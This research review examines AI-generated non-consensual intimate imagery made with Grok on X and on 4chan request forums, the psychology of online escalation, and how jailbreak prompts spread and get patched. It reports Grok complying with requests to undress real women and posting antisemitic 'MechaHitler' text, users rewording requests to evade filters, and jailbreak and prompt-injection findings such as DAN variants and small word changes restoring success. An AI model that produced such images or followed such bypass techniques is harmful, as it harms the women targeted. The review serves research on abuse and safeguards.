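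The abuse was concentrated among a small number of users. Of 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 were behind at least one confirmed case, and 669 of those were behind only one. The other 170 made 56.2% of the cases. Nine users made 309, or 20.3%, which is about one each per day in the sample. The real concentration may be higher, because the sample covered only part of Grok's traffic and probably missed other requests from some of the people who appeared once. Banning the nine could have removed at most about a fifth of the sampled cases, and fewer if they came back under new names.

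Nearly 86% of the abusive conversations had a single target, and about 81% of all targets looked feminine. Private individuals made up 22.7%, but this figure is unreliable because the model assigned the right public role in only 52% of the entries the researchers checked.

The Center's 65% and the Delft 3% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that X's restrictions removed nearly all of the abuse. The Center counted any sexualised image, whoever had asked for it, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for an intimate picture of a real person and a reply that fulfilled it. The Delft researchers also began collecting data more than a month after the first restriction, so they have no earlier sample of their own for comparison, and they say they can't tell whether the abuse had risen, fallen or stayed level. The closest thing to a before-and-after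 comparison is the AI Forensics finding on minimal attire, based on similar measures in December and mid-January, but the group of people who could use the tool had changed in between.

### Contest, imitation and weak safeguards

Some threads on X fit the definition of a social escalation game, but most of what happened there was probably not a contest. Grok's weak safeguards explain much of the volume, and much of the rest looks like people copying what they had just seen.

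The clearest example involves Maddie, a 23-year-old student whose story appeared in The Star. She had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. A second stranger then built on that result, since the original picture had no bikini, by asking Grok to replace the bikini with something far skimpier. Copyleaks describes the same progression in pictures of celebrities, where one user would start with swimwear and others would add props, graphic details or explicit text. It took this as a sign of "collaboration and competition among users", but it did not count how many threads went this way, and Maddie's case involved only two requests.

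Copying was much more common, or at least much easier to see. CIR found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated language, including dozens that were nearly identical. Shared wording is weaker evidence of influence here than usual, because CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which favours similar wording, and because a short command to change someone's clothes is so obvious that thousands of people could come up with it independently. CIR also saw signs of "dogpiling" in the requests about men, where many users joined in humiliating the same target, though users can do this without trying to outdo each other.

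People also shared methods deliberately. Nwachukwu's *TfGBV-Grok Dataset* (2026), a collection of 565 posts about the abuse, contains 481 direct requests and 48 posts that share prompts or techniques. Nwachukwu describes the dataset as unfinished, and it isn't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for X as a whole. Users had less need to explain their methods on X than on 4chan because their requests were public.

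Some users may have cared more about reach than about outdoing other users. X pays some subscribers based on the engagement they attract, and The Quint argues that this gave people a financial reason to post more shocking pictures. Someone who wants views competes with everything else on the feed, and may not know or care who made the last picture.

The evidence for weak safeguards is stronger. AI Forensics says that simple, direct requests were enough and that users did not have to circumvent anything. An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) argues that xAI designed Grok from the start with fewer safeguards than other assistants and ignored earlier warnings. Indicator cites a CNN report that the wave followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with restrictions on Grok's image and video generation.

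Even at the peak, Grok didn't comply with every request. Reuters confirmed full or partial compliance in only 28 of its 102 cases, though the true number may be higher because many of the posts disappeared within 90 minutes. Users whose requests failed could easily reword them and try again. As X blocked more phrases in January, parts of the trend came to resemble a filter contest.

An earlier incident is harder to classify. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic text and called itself "MechaHitler", which Fontana and colleagues cite as an early sign of the risks of putting a chatbot in public threads. The incident resembles what happened to Tay, but offensive replies can come from a model's training or instructions as well as from the people prompting it. It would count as an escalation game only if users had goaded Grok and built on one another's results, which the posts alone don't establish.

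Grok's website and app offer a rough test of how much the audience mattered, because people can make images there without automatically posting them. These images were far more explicit than the ones on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The comparison is imperfect, since the website and app had looser limits and may have attracted different people, some of whom shared their results on Telegram. Still, it suggests that many users will go as far as the model lets them, whether or not they have an audience.

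## Forums where some users request and others produce

On a request forum, a person who wants a picture has to get someone else to make it, whereas anyone on X could ask Grok for one in a short reply. Most people who ask on a forum get nothing, so the producers have a lot of power. They choose whose photos to work on, and some make requesters first reveal things about the woman in the picture.

### How an exchange works

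The fullest description comes from the study of 4chan's Adult Requests board by Cui and colleagues. An exchange there usually has four steps:

1. A requester posts a photograph, usually an ordinary one of a clothed woman, and says what they want done to it. Sometimes the photo alone, or a famous name, is the whole request.
2. A producer who is following the thread picks a request.
3. The producer makes the image or video and posts it as a reply, where everyone can see it.
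4. Other users react and add requests of their own, sometimes for the same edit of a different woman.

Some producers start the exchange themselves by opening a thread with a "menu". In one such thread, requesters had to post a single picture, choose one of three sexual scenes and wait for their video before they could ask for another.

López G. saw the same division of labour during the 2026 Winter Olympics, when 4chan users asked for fake nudes of female athletes and more skilled users, known on the forum as "wizards", supplied them.

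### Forty-one days on the Adult Requests board

Cui and colleagues collected the board's archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, a total of 3,661 threads with 80,366 posts. They identified 24,105 items of synthetic NCII, or almost 600 a day, and about a third were videos. They also found 16,876 requests, of which 22.6% seem to have received an answer. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items and were the targets of about 75% of the requests.

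The researchers relied on software for nearly all of the sorting, and each step could go wrong in its own way:

| Decision | Method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sexual image entirely AI-made? | A commercial AI-image detector | Counts invented people as real targets |
| Has AI undressed someone in a real photo? | A classifier trained on 103 pairs of original and altered photos | May mistake genuine nudes for fakes |
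| Is a video synthetic NCII? | Counted every video, after over 98% of a sample of 200 proved to be AI-made sexual content | Includes a few that don't belong |
| Is the target a celebrity? | Two rounds of checking by Google's Gemini model, 88% accurate on 100 images | Misses lesser-known celebrities |
| Is a post a request? | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 95% accurate on 200 posts | Can err either way |
| Did anyone answer the request? | A search for the same face, or the same name, elsewhere in the thread | Misses unclear faces and private deliveries |

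The total of 24,105 is fairly reliable. The classifier for undressed photos is the weakest part of the count, although it made no mistakes on its 42 test images. It learned by comparing original photos with undressed versions, and if the originals showed clothed people, it may have learned only to recognise nudity. It would then label real nude photos as fakes. But it contributed only 2,363 images, so even if every one were wrong, the total would fall by about a tenth.

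The 55.8% is less certain. If the celebrity check was wrong for 12% of items and all the errors went the same way, the true share could be from about 44% to 68%. The errors probably inflate the figure. Cui and colleagues counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, and Gemini probably wouldn't recognize most of them, especially since it was told to name someone only when very confident. Invented women would usually count as non-celebrities too. Private individuals clearly make up a large share of the targets, but they may not be the majority.

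Cui and colleagues contrast their figure with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people. Some of the difference comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes, a large site in the earlier studies, allowed only celebrity targets. But changes in the tools also give good reason to expect a real shift. Making a LoRA of someone takes about 20 clear photographs, which are easy to find for an actress but often hard for a classmate, while newer tools can undress or animate a person from one photo.

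Cui and colleagues think the true answer rate is higher than 22.6%, because face matching fails when a face is turned away or blurred. But the method can also overcount, because it accepts any matching picture in the thread. One picture of an actress could count as the answer to several requests, including requests posted after it.

### The named producers

About 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, so Cui and colleagues could follow only users who gave a name. They found 61 named users who had each posted at least five items and who together posted 4,981, or 20.7% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, about 19 a day, and the top ten accounted for nearly two thirds of the group's items.

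The 61 people produced just over a fifth of the material, which is a lot for so few, but anonymous users posted the rest. Those users could be thousands of occasional producers or a few dozen busy ones, and some could be the same 61 people posting without their names. So we don't know how concentrated production is.

The named producers also influence whom others target. Six of the top ten had opened at least one thread with rules about acceptable requests. One accepted only requests for Asian women and ruled out celebrities and Instagram personalities. Another said they preferred "pretty, young, women". Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and said that requests with these details were more likely to be filled. The details make the abuse worse because strangers then have a fake nude with a real name attached.

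These rules also complicate one of the paper's main arguments, in which Cui and colleagues treat requests as direct evidence of whom users want to target. In a thread that bans celebrities, a requester has to pick a private person, so some of the apparent demand for pictures of ordinary women may reflect what producers are willing to make.

Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical guidance, such as what hardware to buy and how to train a LoRA. A requester who learns to do this no longer has to wait for a producer.

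### Do producers create the demand?

Cui and colleagues base their claim that the leading producer drives demand on timing, since requests peaked when this person opened new threads. Other explanations also fit that timing.

People who already wanted a picture may have been waiting for someone likely to make it. A new thread would then gather their requests on one day without creating new demand. Requesters may also have moved over from other threads. If the board was already busy when the producer opened threads, outside events may be the reason. The Winter Olympics fell within the 41 days, and López G. found that the Games themselves prompted requests.

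Counting requests across the whole board before and after each new thread would help show whether the thread created new demand. A dip a few days later would suggest that people had just asked sooner, and a drop in other threads would suggest that they had moved to the new one. A lasting rise in the board's total number of requests would be much better evidence of new demand.

A study of how a leading producer's unplanned absences affect requests would need a baseline, meaning an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Cuevas and Ribeiro use one in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) to study how a new US law and the closure of MrDeepFakes affected weekly posts, contributors and requests on 4chan and two other sites. Researchers could apply the same method to the absences. If requests fell well below the baseline each time, the case for causation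 would be much stronger than it is now.

Producers probably increase the number of requests to some extent. Asking takes seconds, but there is little point if nobody ever answers. We can't tell from the data how many of those requesters would otherwise have gone to another producer or used an app.

### Who supplies the tools

Producers often get the software they need from other forum users. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to AI pornography, all from June to November 2025. The 4chan comments came from a single long-running discussion on the /b/ board, which users continued in a new thread whenever the old one filled up. In November the discussion moved to the Adult Requests board, two months before Cui and colleagues began collecting data there.

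| | 4chan | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Models, LoRAs, guides and links to file-sharing sites | Links to paid "nudify" apps |
| Who supplies it | Producers and "educators", who teach others | Promoters, most of whom post only a few times |
| What the supplier gets | Mostly praise and replies | Often credit to spend in the app |
| What the user needs | A suitable computer and some patience | A photograph and usually some money |

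4chan users link to the same guides at the top of each new thread. Medeiros and colleagues used these guides to find 156 LoRAs made to reproduce 141 famous women, and found none for men. On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a nudify app, and two thirds of these contained a referral link, which can earn the poster free credit. One advertisement drew 380 further replies with such links, some probably from bots.

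The method partly explains the contrast between the platforms. Medeiros and colleagues searched Reddit only for paid apps, because the discussions there were too varied for the classifier they used on 4chan. They would have missed many Reddit users who taught each other to use free software. Still, the nudification model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there and only 18 times on Reddit, so the difference is probably real. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, the research group that also published Oehmig's study, describes a similar split. It found that links on 4chan lead to guides and open-source software, while links on X lead to commercial sites and Grok.

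Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images on 4chan and found answers to only 62 of them (0.4%), which looks very different from Cui and colleagues' findings. They worked only from text and counted a post as an answer only if it replied directly to the request and their software labelled it as sharing something, so they would have missed images posted without a reply to the request. The software also missed many posts that should have had this label. The paper's monthly figures add to the doubt, because 100 to 200 requests in most months can't total 17,702 in less than six months. Requests in the /b/ discussion may well have been answered less often than those on the Adult Requests board, since /b/ catered more to people who made their own images, but probably not fifty times less often.

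If requests mostly go unanswered, some requesters will presumably learn to make the images themselves. In the 4chan data, 71 named users began posting images after first taking part in some other way, and 40 of them (56.3%) had already had contact with an educator. We can't tell whether the educators made a difference without knowing how many of the users who never posted images had also had such contact.

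### Production that no company sees

Cui and colleagues traced most of the material to a few open-weight models. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images and Flux for another 15.3%, while the video model Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. These shares are based on a commercial detector's estimates of which model produced each file, and they exclude edited photographs, which the detector handles badly.

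When a producer runs an image model at home, its developer can't refuse prompts, ban accounts or check logs to see whether many people are requesting images of the same woman. Outsiders can see only what users choose to post on the forum, and users may start posting less. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some are learning to make images in private as the legal risks of sharing them grow.

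Commercial models still appear in these forums, though. In the /b/ discussion, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. A mention could be a question or a complaint, so this doesn't mean Grok made more of the pictures. Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of people jailbreaking mainstream services. Nudify apps are a different case because their operators could see all requests but are in the business of fulfilling them.

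### Orders, status and money

Producers on request forums have an audience that rewards them with status. In the 4chan posts that Oehmig collected, the word "wiz" appears 777 times. Users call producers "Boss" or "Master", and some openly offer "praise and adoration" in return for a picture. ISD found producers who said they made pictures for the community's approval. Oehmig and ISD cover nearly the same months on 4chan, so their findings are less independent than they look, but Cui and colleagues also name recognition as a motive.

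Money is another motive. Some producers put their Discord or Telegram contact details in their usernames and seem to use free pictures as samples to attract paying customers. ISD found others who posted links to Patreon pages. When a producer posts an impressive video, it is hard to tell whether they are showing off, advertising or both.

The demands can be extreme. Oehmig found many requests for humiliating scenes, some of them racist, and ISD describes a user who wanted pictures of a teacher in order to threaten her job. But neither study followed requests over time, so we can't tell from them whether the demands are getting worse. A requester who sees a result and wants the same for another woman adds a victim without asking for anything more extreme. In a menu thread, the producer limits how far a request can go by having everyone choose from the same list.

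Requesters seem to compete for the producer's attention. About one request in five gets an answer, so they have a reason to stand out, and some producers tell them to do so by naming the target and saying how they know her. This pushes requesters to expose more about their targets, which is a kind of escalation, though it doesn't require each picture to outdo the last.

Direct contests between producers are harder to find. The closest example is the "challenge" wording that Oehmig found, and the studies don't describe producers taking turns to outdo each other. One reason may be that many targets are private individuals. Cui and colleagues found pictures of one celebrity in 38 threads, but pictures of private individuals rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so few other producers would have seen them or tried to go further.

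The most extreme material may also be shared outside public forums. Medeiros and colleagues found experienced users who said they kept their "more extreme" images for private groups on the encrypted messaging app Session. Researchers who collect only public posts would miss any contest in those groups.

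## Why people go further in front of peers

Psychologists have several explanations for why people go further when others are watching, but most of their evidence comes from arguments about news and politics rather than AI. A more mundane explanation is that a bigger crowd contains more extreme people.

### What people who break chatbots say about it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately got language models to produce output that the models' makers didn't want. They held the interviews by video in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Most interviewees were men, and their jobs ranged from senior research posts to doing inventory at a cannabis farm.

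The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages in the interviews and built their account from the labels, a method called grounded theory. One of the three people who did the labelling had also been interviewed. Grounded theory is a good way to find out what motives exist, but it can't show how common each is among people who jailbreak models.

Most interviewees did it for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Others were curious, and one described getting trapped for an hour or two in something they hadn't meant to try. Many also worried about what AI could do. One wanted the public to see that AI companies don't have their models under control, and another wanted to warn developers that some applications were too easy to attack and shouldn't be built. Some tested models for a living.

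None of the interviewees said they wanted to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal, but what the interviewees tried to get from the models supports their account to some extent. They asked for drug recipes and ideas for crimes, but also for instructions for raising the dead. They have little in common with someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, even if both use a jailbreak.

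The interviewees described the activity as a team effort. They borrowed each other's prompts, credited the people who thought of them, and talked in group chats, which one interviewee compared to improvised comedy. Even professional testers built their tools from what people posted on Twitter. Many mentioned social credit as a motive, and one saw publishing the output and replying to people who responded as part of the play.

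This shows that people build on one another's attempts, which is part of an escalation game. But recruitment probably made the activity look more sociable than it is, since someone who jailbreaks a model at home and tells nobody would not have been in those discussions. The interviews also took place when chatbots were new. *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025) notes that companies have since blocked some of the methods, although the motives may well have lasted longer.

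### Copying the people already there

People often adjust their behaviour to match what those around them seem to be doing. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) describes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a volunteer had to say which of three lines matched another. The seven other people in the room were secretly working for Asch. Volunteers normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but when the others all gave the same wrong answer, they were wrong 36.8% of the time. One ally who answered correctly cut the errors by three quarters. People also conformed much less when they could answer in private.

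Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, ran an experiment much closer to an online thread. They paid 667 people in the US to take a quiz and then join a discussion of a news article. The quiz was either easy or nearly impossible, to put people in a good or bad mood. The discussion opened with either three civil comments or three troll posts, and everyone had to write at least one comment. Two experts then judged whether each new comment was trolling, without knowing which version its author had seen.

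| | Civil opening comments | Troll posts at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% of new comments were trolling | 47% |
| Very hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Among people in a good mood, seeing troll posts at the start of a discussion raised the odds of trolling by 68%. The researchers decided who saw those posts, so the difference can't be due to trolls seeking out nasty threads. This is strong evidence that ordinary people behave worse when others already have.

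This study is weaker evidence of escalation. The experts judged only whether a comment was trolling, not how bad it was, and later comments in a thread were not significantly more likely to be trolling than earlier ones. A bad start made trolling more common, but the rate then stayed roughly the same.

Cheng and colleagues found a steeper pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website. They measured how often other users flagged the fifth post in a short exchange as abusive when its author was new to the exchange. Users flagged 2% of these posts when none of the first four had been flagged, 7% when one had, and 49% when all four had. These figures don't show that the earlier posts caused the later abuse, because people on a real website choose which arguments to join, and a person who enters a thread after four abusive posts may well have come looking for a fight.

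Conformity could explain much of what happened on X, where CIR found dozens of nearly identical requests to Grok. Someone who sees a stranger ask for a bikini edit learns that people on X make such requests, and can copy the words. If people are conforming, newcomers should go as far as the users they see and no further, unless going further is itself the norm. The 4chan contests came close to creating such a norm, because their instructions included finding new ways past the filters.

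Newcomers may also misjudge the norm. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing their posts, and found that readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage. In an image thread, people who gave up or decided against posting usually leave no trace, so the thread can easily look more extreme than the people reading it.

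Peers can also hold people back. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* reports an experiment in which 61 participants moved much closer to cautious peers than to risk-seeking ones. If people react to AI images in the same way, one visibly reluctant member might have more influence than one daring member. But a thread for beating filters attracts few cautious people, and those who read it have little reason to post.

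### Discussion among people who agree

Like-minded people tend to hold more extreme views after discussing an issue together, an effect known as group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers reported that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme, so people weren't just saying what the rest of the group wanted to hear.

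Sunstein gives two main reasons for the effect. People want to look good to the group, and they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people stated their views and how often they heard others' views, and found that simply repeating an opinion also made it more extreme. This shift was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

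Group polarisation strengthens whatever the majority already thinks, so it doesn't always push people towards greater risk. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of the research, points out that a cautious group can become more cautious. Polarisation also depends on agreement within the group. In two experiments with 455 students, reported in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, members of evenly split groups moved towards each other, and this effect was much larger than the usual polarisation.

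This explanation fits the political threads on 4chan best, because users there shared an outlook and passed around the same tutorials and slogans. Sunstein writes of "iterated polarization games", in which like-minded people keep meeting without hearing the other side. The explanation fits the Taylor Swift contest less well, because the experiments measured opinions, and a person can ask for a nastier picture without changing their opinions.

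When women on X objected to the pictures made of them, some users made even more explicit ones. The research on polite discussions in Colorado would not lead us to expect this, because the audience on X included the women and their friends, which should have weakened polarisation.

### Likes, praise and rank

People may also go further because they were rewarded for earlier attempts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this with the post histories of 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged posts got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The researchers accounted for how much each person normally posted and the feedback on their other posts.

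That is a small effect. If the relationship held for much larger numbers, a hundredfold jump in likes would mean only about 15 to 20% more outrage the next day, so likes alone are very unlikely to explain the fourteenfold rise in the number of images Grok posted. But newer users in the Twitter study reacted more strongly to feedback than experienced ones, and almost everyone making pictures with Grok was new to it.

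Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 people. Participants first scrolled through twelve posts from their supposed new network. For some, three quarters of the posts were outraged, and for the rest, all were neutral. Over 30 turns, they then chose one of two posts to publish and saw how many likes it got. People who had seen an outraged feed chose the outraged post on the first turn by odds of about five to one, before they had received any likes. In the first experiment, outraged posts earned more likes, and people in both groups chose them more often as the turns went by.

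People copied a norm in their first choice and learned from rewards in later ones. In the second experiment, people with a neutral feed earned more likes for neutral posts and learned to choose those. Likes can therefore make people milder if their peers reward restraint. The experiments can't show how much people care about likes in ordinary life, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many as they could.

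How a site displays feedback may also matter. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) simulated people who learn from reactions to their posts, and found that opinions became more extreme when people could see likes but not dislikes. On 4chan, users could see disapproval, but it sometimes encouraged them to go further, as praise did. One complaint, for example, was that a swimsuit picture was too tame.

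People who compete for status have to beat the best picture in the thread, because a copy of it brings little status, whereas people who only want likes can repeat whatever worked last time. Of all the explanations, competition for status comes closest to the definition of an escalation game. The compliments in the 4chan contests and the forum habit of calling skilled producers "wizards" both fit this explanation.

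The evidence for it is thin, though, and comes mostly from forum posts and interviews. Neither shows that a user went further because someone else had just done well. Most people on 4chan also post anonymously, so they can't easily turn praise for a picture into a reputation that lasts across threads. The named producers could, but there is little sign that they competed with each other.

### Anonymity and forbidden things

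Anonymous people may feel less restrained because nobody can hold them to account. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests this, but their own experiment couldn't test it because every participant had a random username.

Anonymity may help explain why 4chan threads are so extreme, but it can't easily explain why a thread would get worse from one day to the next, because its users were just as anonymous the day before. Anonymity also wasn't necessary for the abuse on X, where people made requests from accounts that others could look up, though many of those accounts may not have used real names. And anonymity could weaken peer pressure as well as the fear of outsiders, since Asch's volunteers conformed less when they answered privately.

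People sometimes want something more because it is forbidden. Psychologists call this reactance, a term Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. Reactance would explain why some 4chan users treated each new restriction on image generators as an invitation to get around it. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed defined testing a model as getting it to do something its creators did not want, which makes defying the creators part of the aim.

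But someone who enjoys beating a filter may just like puzzles rather than be reacting against the ban. Someone who resents the ban should want the forbidden picture itself and be happy to get it easily, while a puzzle-solver should lose interest once getting it becomes easy.

Neither motive was needed on X while Grok complied with plain requests. Once X added restrictions, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply. If reactance had been the main force, people should have tried harder to get them. Some may have, and a count of published images would miss the requests Grok refused, but any backlash was too weak to keep the share up.

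### A bigger crowd

These mechanisms all change how a person behaves. But the worst picture in a thread can also become more extreme because more people have joined, even if nobody behaves differently.

Suppose we rate requests for severity from 1 to 10, and every person always asks for the same level. Out of every 1,000 people, 900 ask for level 1, 90 for level 4, nine for level 7 and one for level 10. The average is then 1.33. If people join a thread at random, this is what we should expect to see as it grows:

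| People in the thread | Average request | Chance that someone asks for level 7 or worse | Chance that someone asks for level 10 | Expected level of the worst request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.33 | 10% | 1% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 63% | 10% | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | Almost 100% | 63% | 8.9 |

If a share *p* of people would ask for something, the chance that at least one person in a group of *n* would ask is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At level 10, where *p* is 0.001, the chance for a group of 100 is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%.

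Someone who remembers only the worst picture each day would see a thread climb from about 3 to nearly 9, and might reasonably conclude that its members were egging each other on. News coverage has the same problem because reporters tend to write about the worst examples.

The average can also rise without anyone changing what they ask for, if popular posts attract people who tend to make more extreme requests. Suppose a shocking picture spreads and attracts 100 newcomers, of whom 60 ask for level 1, 30 for level 4, nine for level 7 and one for level 10. Their average is 2.53, almost twice that of the original members. The thread's average would rise further if people who make milder requests got bored and left.

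Social media users increasingly sort themselves into groups of similar people, according to research summarised in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*. Cheng and colleagues found that the share of posts on CNN's website that other users flagged rose from about 3% to 4% between the first and second halves of their data, but they accept that later arrivals may have been more prone to trolling. Brady and colleagues likewise say that outraged people may choose to follow more extreme accounts, as well as learning outrage from them.

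Selection must explain some of what happened with Grok, because so many people joined in so quickly. It can't fully explain how groups behave online, since Cheng's experiment ruled it out by design and still found a large effect. But that experiment found people copying bad behaviour, and there is much less evidence that each person tries to go further than the last.

### How to tell the explanations apart

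The explanations predict different things, and some of the differences should be visible in ordinary records of who asked for what:

| Explanation | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Conformity | Newcomers match the level they find, whether it is high or low |
| Group polarisation | Opinions shift along with requests, mostly in like-minded groups |
| Likes and praise | People repeat whatever earned approval, even if it was mild |
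| Status competition | People try to pass the current best, and copies earn little |
| Anonymity | The same person asks for worse things from an account that others can't trace |
| Reactance | A visible refusal leads to more requests for the thing refused |
| Selection | Each person's requests stay level, while newcomers are more extreme than existing members |

Selection is the easiest explanation to check. Researchers could have raters score the requests of everyone who made several, without seeing the dates, and test whether each person's later requests were more extreme than their earlier ones. If a thread gets more extreme while its individual members don't, new arrivals must account for the change. Comparing the thread with a shuffled version of its posts isn't enough, because a thread that attracts steadily more extreme people will escalate more than the shuffled version even if nobody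 is trying to outdo anyone.

The users who made repeated requests in the Delft study of Grok are a possible starting point, but the sample would have missed many of the steps between their requests.

If one person's requests become more extreme, that doesn't prove peers caused it, because people also get better at using the software and bored with what they already have. One user, for example, needed no encouragement to keep asking Grok for a smaller and more transparent bikini.

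An experiment could separate these influences properly. It would need a harmless task that allows degrees of success, such as getting a chatbot to be as rude as possible about a fictional character. The researchers would randomly decide whether each person could see other people's results, and also whether other people could see theirs. That gives four groups:

- People who neither see nor are seen would show how far individuals go by themselves.
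- People who see others' results but stay hidden would show the effect of copying, because they have no audience to impress.
- People who are seen but can't see others would show the effect of having an audience.
- People who both see and are seen would be in something like a real thread, and if they went much further than the separate effects of copying and an audience would suggest, that would be good evidence for a contest.

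The study could follow Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which split participants into 32 separate copies of the discussion so that one unusually nasty person could spoil only one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 35% and 47% trolling, researchers would need about 260 people in each group, or more than 1,000 altogether. In practice they would need more, because people in the same thread influence one another and so aren't fully independent.

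## How prompt techniques spread and what many attempts do to the odds

People trying to push a model further rarely have to write a prompt from scratch, because they can copy one that has already worked. Most shared jailbreaks never catch on, but a few spread from site to site for months as users create variants, until a company blocks them and users switch to others.

The most detailed record of this comes from ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They relied mostly on the labels that users had given the prompts, so the count depends on what users called a jailbreak. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) went through 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the same project's dataset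 and kept only about a third, because they wanted general-purpose prompts that work with any forbidden question. Many of the rest were long role-play stories, each written to get one particular kind of explicit text.

### From one post to many copies

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak, and 79% of these had shared exactly one. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting an average of nine each. The busiest, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them when new models came out.

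The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", but these are groups of prompts, not of people. The researchers measured how similar the wording of every pair of prompts was and let an algorithm sort the similar ones into clusters, so each cluster is roughly one technique and its variants. Most clusters were tiny:

| | Clusters with fewer than nine prompts | Larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all clusters | 91% | 9% |
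| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |
| Average success rate on GPT-3.5 | 64% | 69% |

The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread and weak ones disappear. Their own tests don't support this very well, because prompts from small clusters worked almost as often as those from large ones. Luck, timing and a memorable name may have mattered more than effectiveness. Larger clusters also lasted longer partly because they contained more prompts. A cluster of thirty has more chances to include a late prompt than a cluster of two.

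Techniques usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-collection websites 23 days later on average. The best known, a role-play prompt that users called DAN, appeared on one subreddit on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. Another family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly because they feared companies would notice. Users who want a technique to keep working therefore have a reason to hide it, even if they also want to show it off.

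These dates show when a prompt appeared somewhere, but not who copied it from whom. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) traces copying much more closely in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Each player guards a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to talk other players' models into granting access. Such an attack is a prompt injection, a text that gets a model to set aside its instructions. Players can read every attack on their own account, but the game doesn't show them the text of attacks on anyone else.

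Chen and colleagues therefore compared attacks that a player had received with similar ones that were circulating at the same time but that the player had never received. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of the matched ones. They rarely reused near-misses, where the model's reply looked like a success but didn't count as one under the rules. In about 23% of the successful hijacks, where the model granted access directly, the attacker had received the text before first using it.

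This is good evidence that people copy what they have seen work. But the 10% figure won't carry over to a message board, because the game rewarded players for successful attacks and players could have found some of the texts elsewhere. Most of the copying also came from players who were already attacking others. Being beaten gave them a new attack to use, but there is little sign that it led players who weren't attacking to start.

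### Patching and replacement

Companies can learn from shared prompts too. Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time. Prompts from the larger clusters got an answer to a forbidden question 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version.

Without a jailbreak, each of the three versions answered the forbidden questions about 41% of the time, since many were fairly mild requests for legal or financial advice. By November, adding a famous jailbreak made the model much less likely to answer. It even refused to add one and one when the sum came with an old jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently trained the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the jailbreaks themselves.

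Changing about one word in twenty raised the average prompt's success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, which is still far below the March level. The best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time in November without any changes, perhaps because they were less well known.

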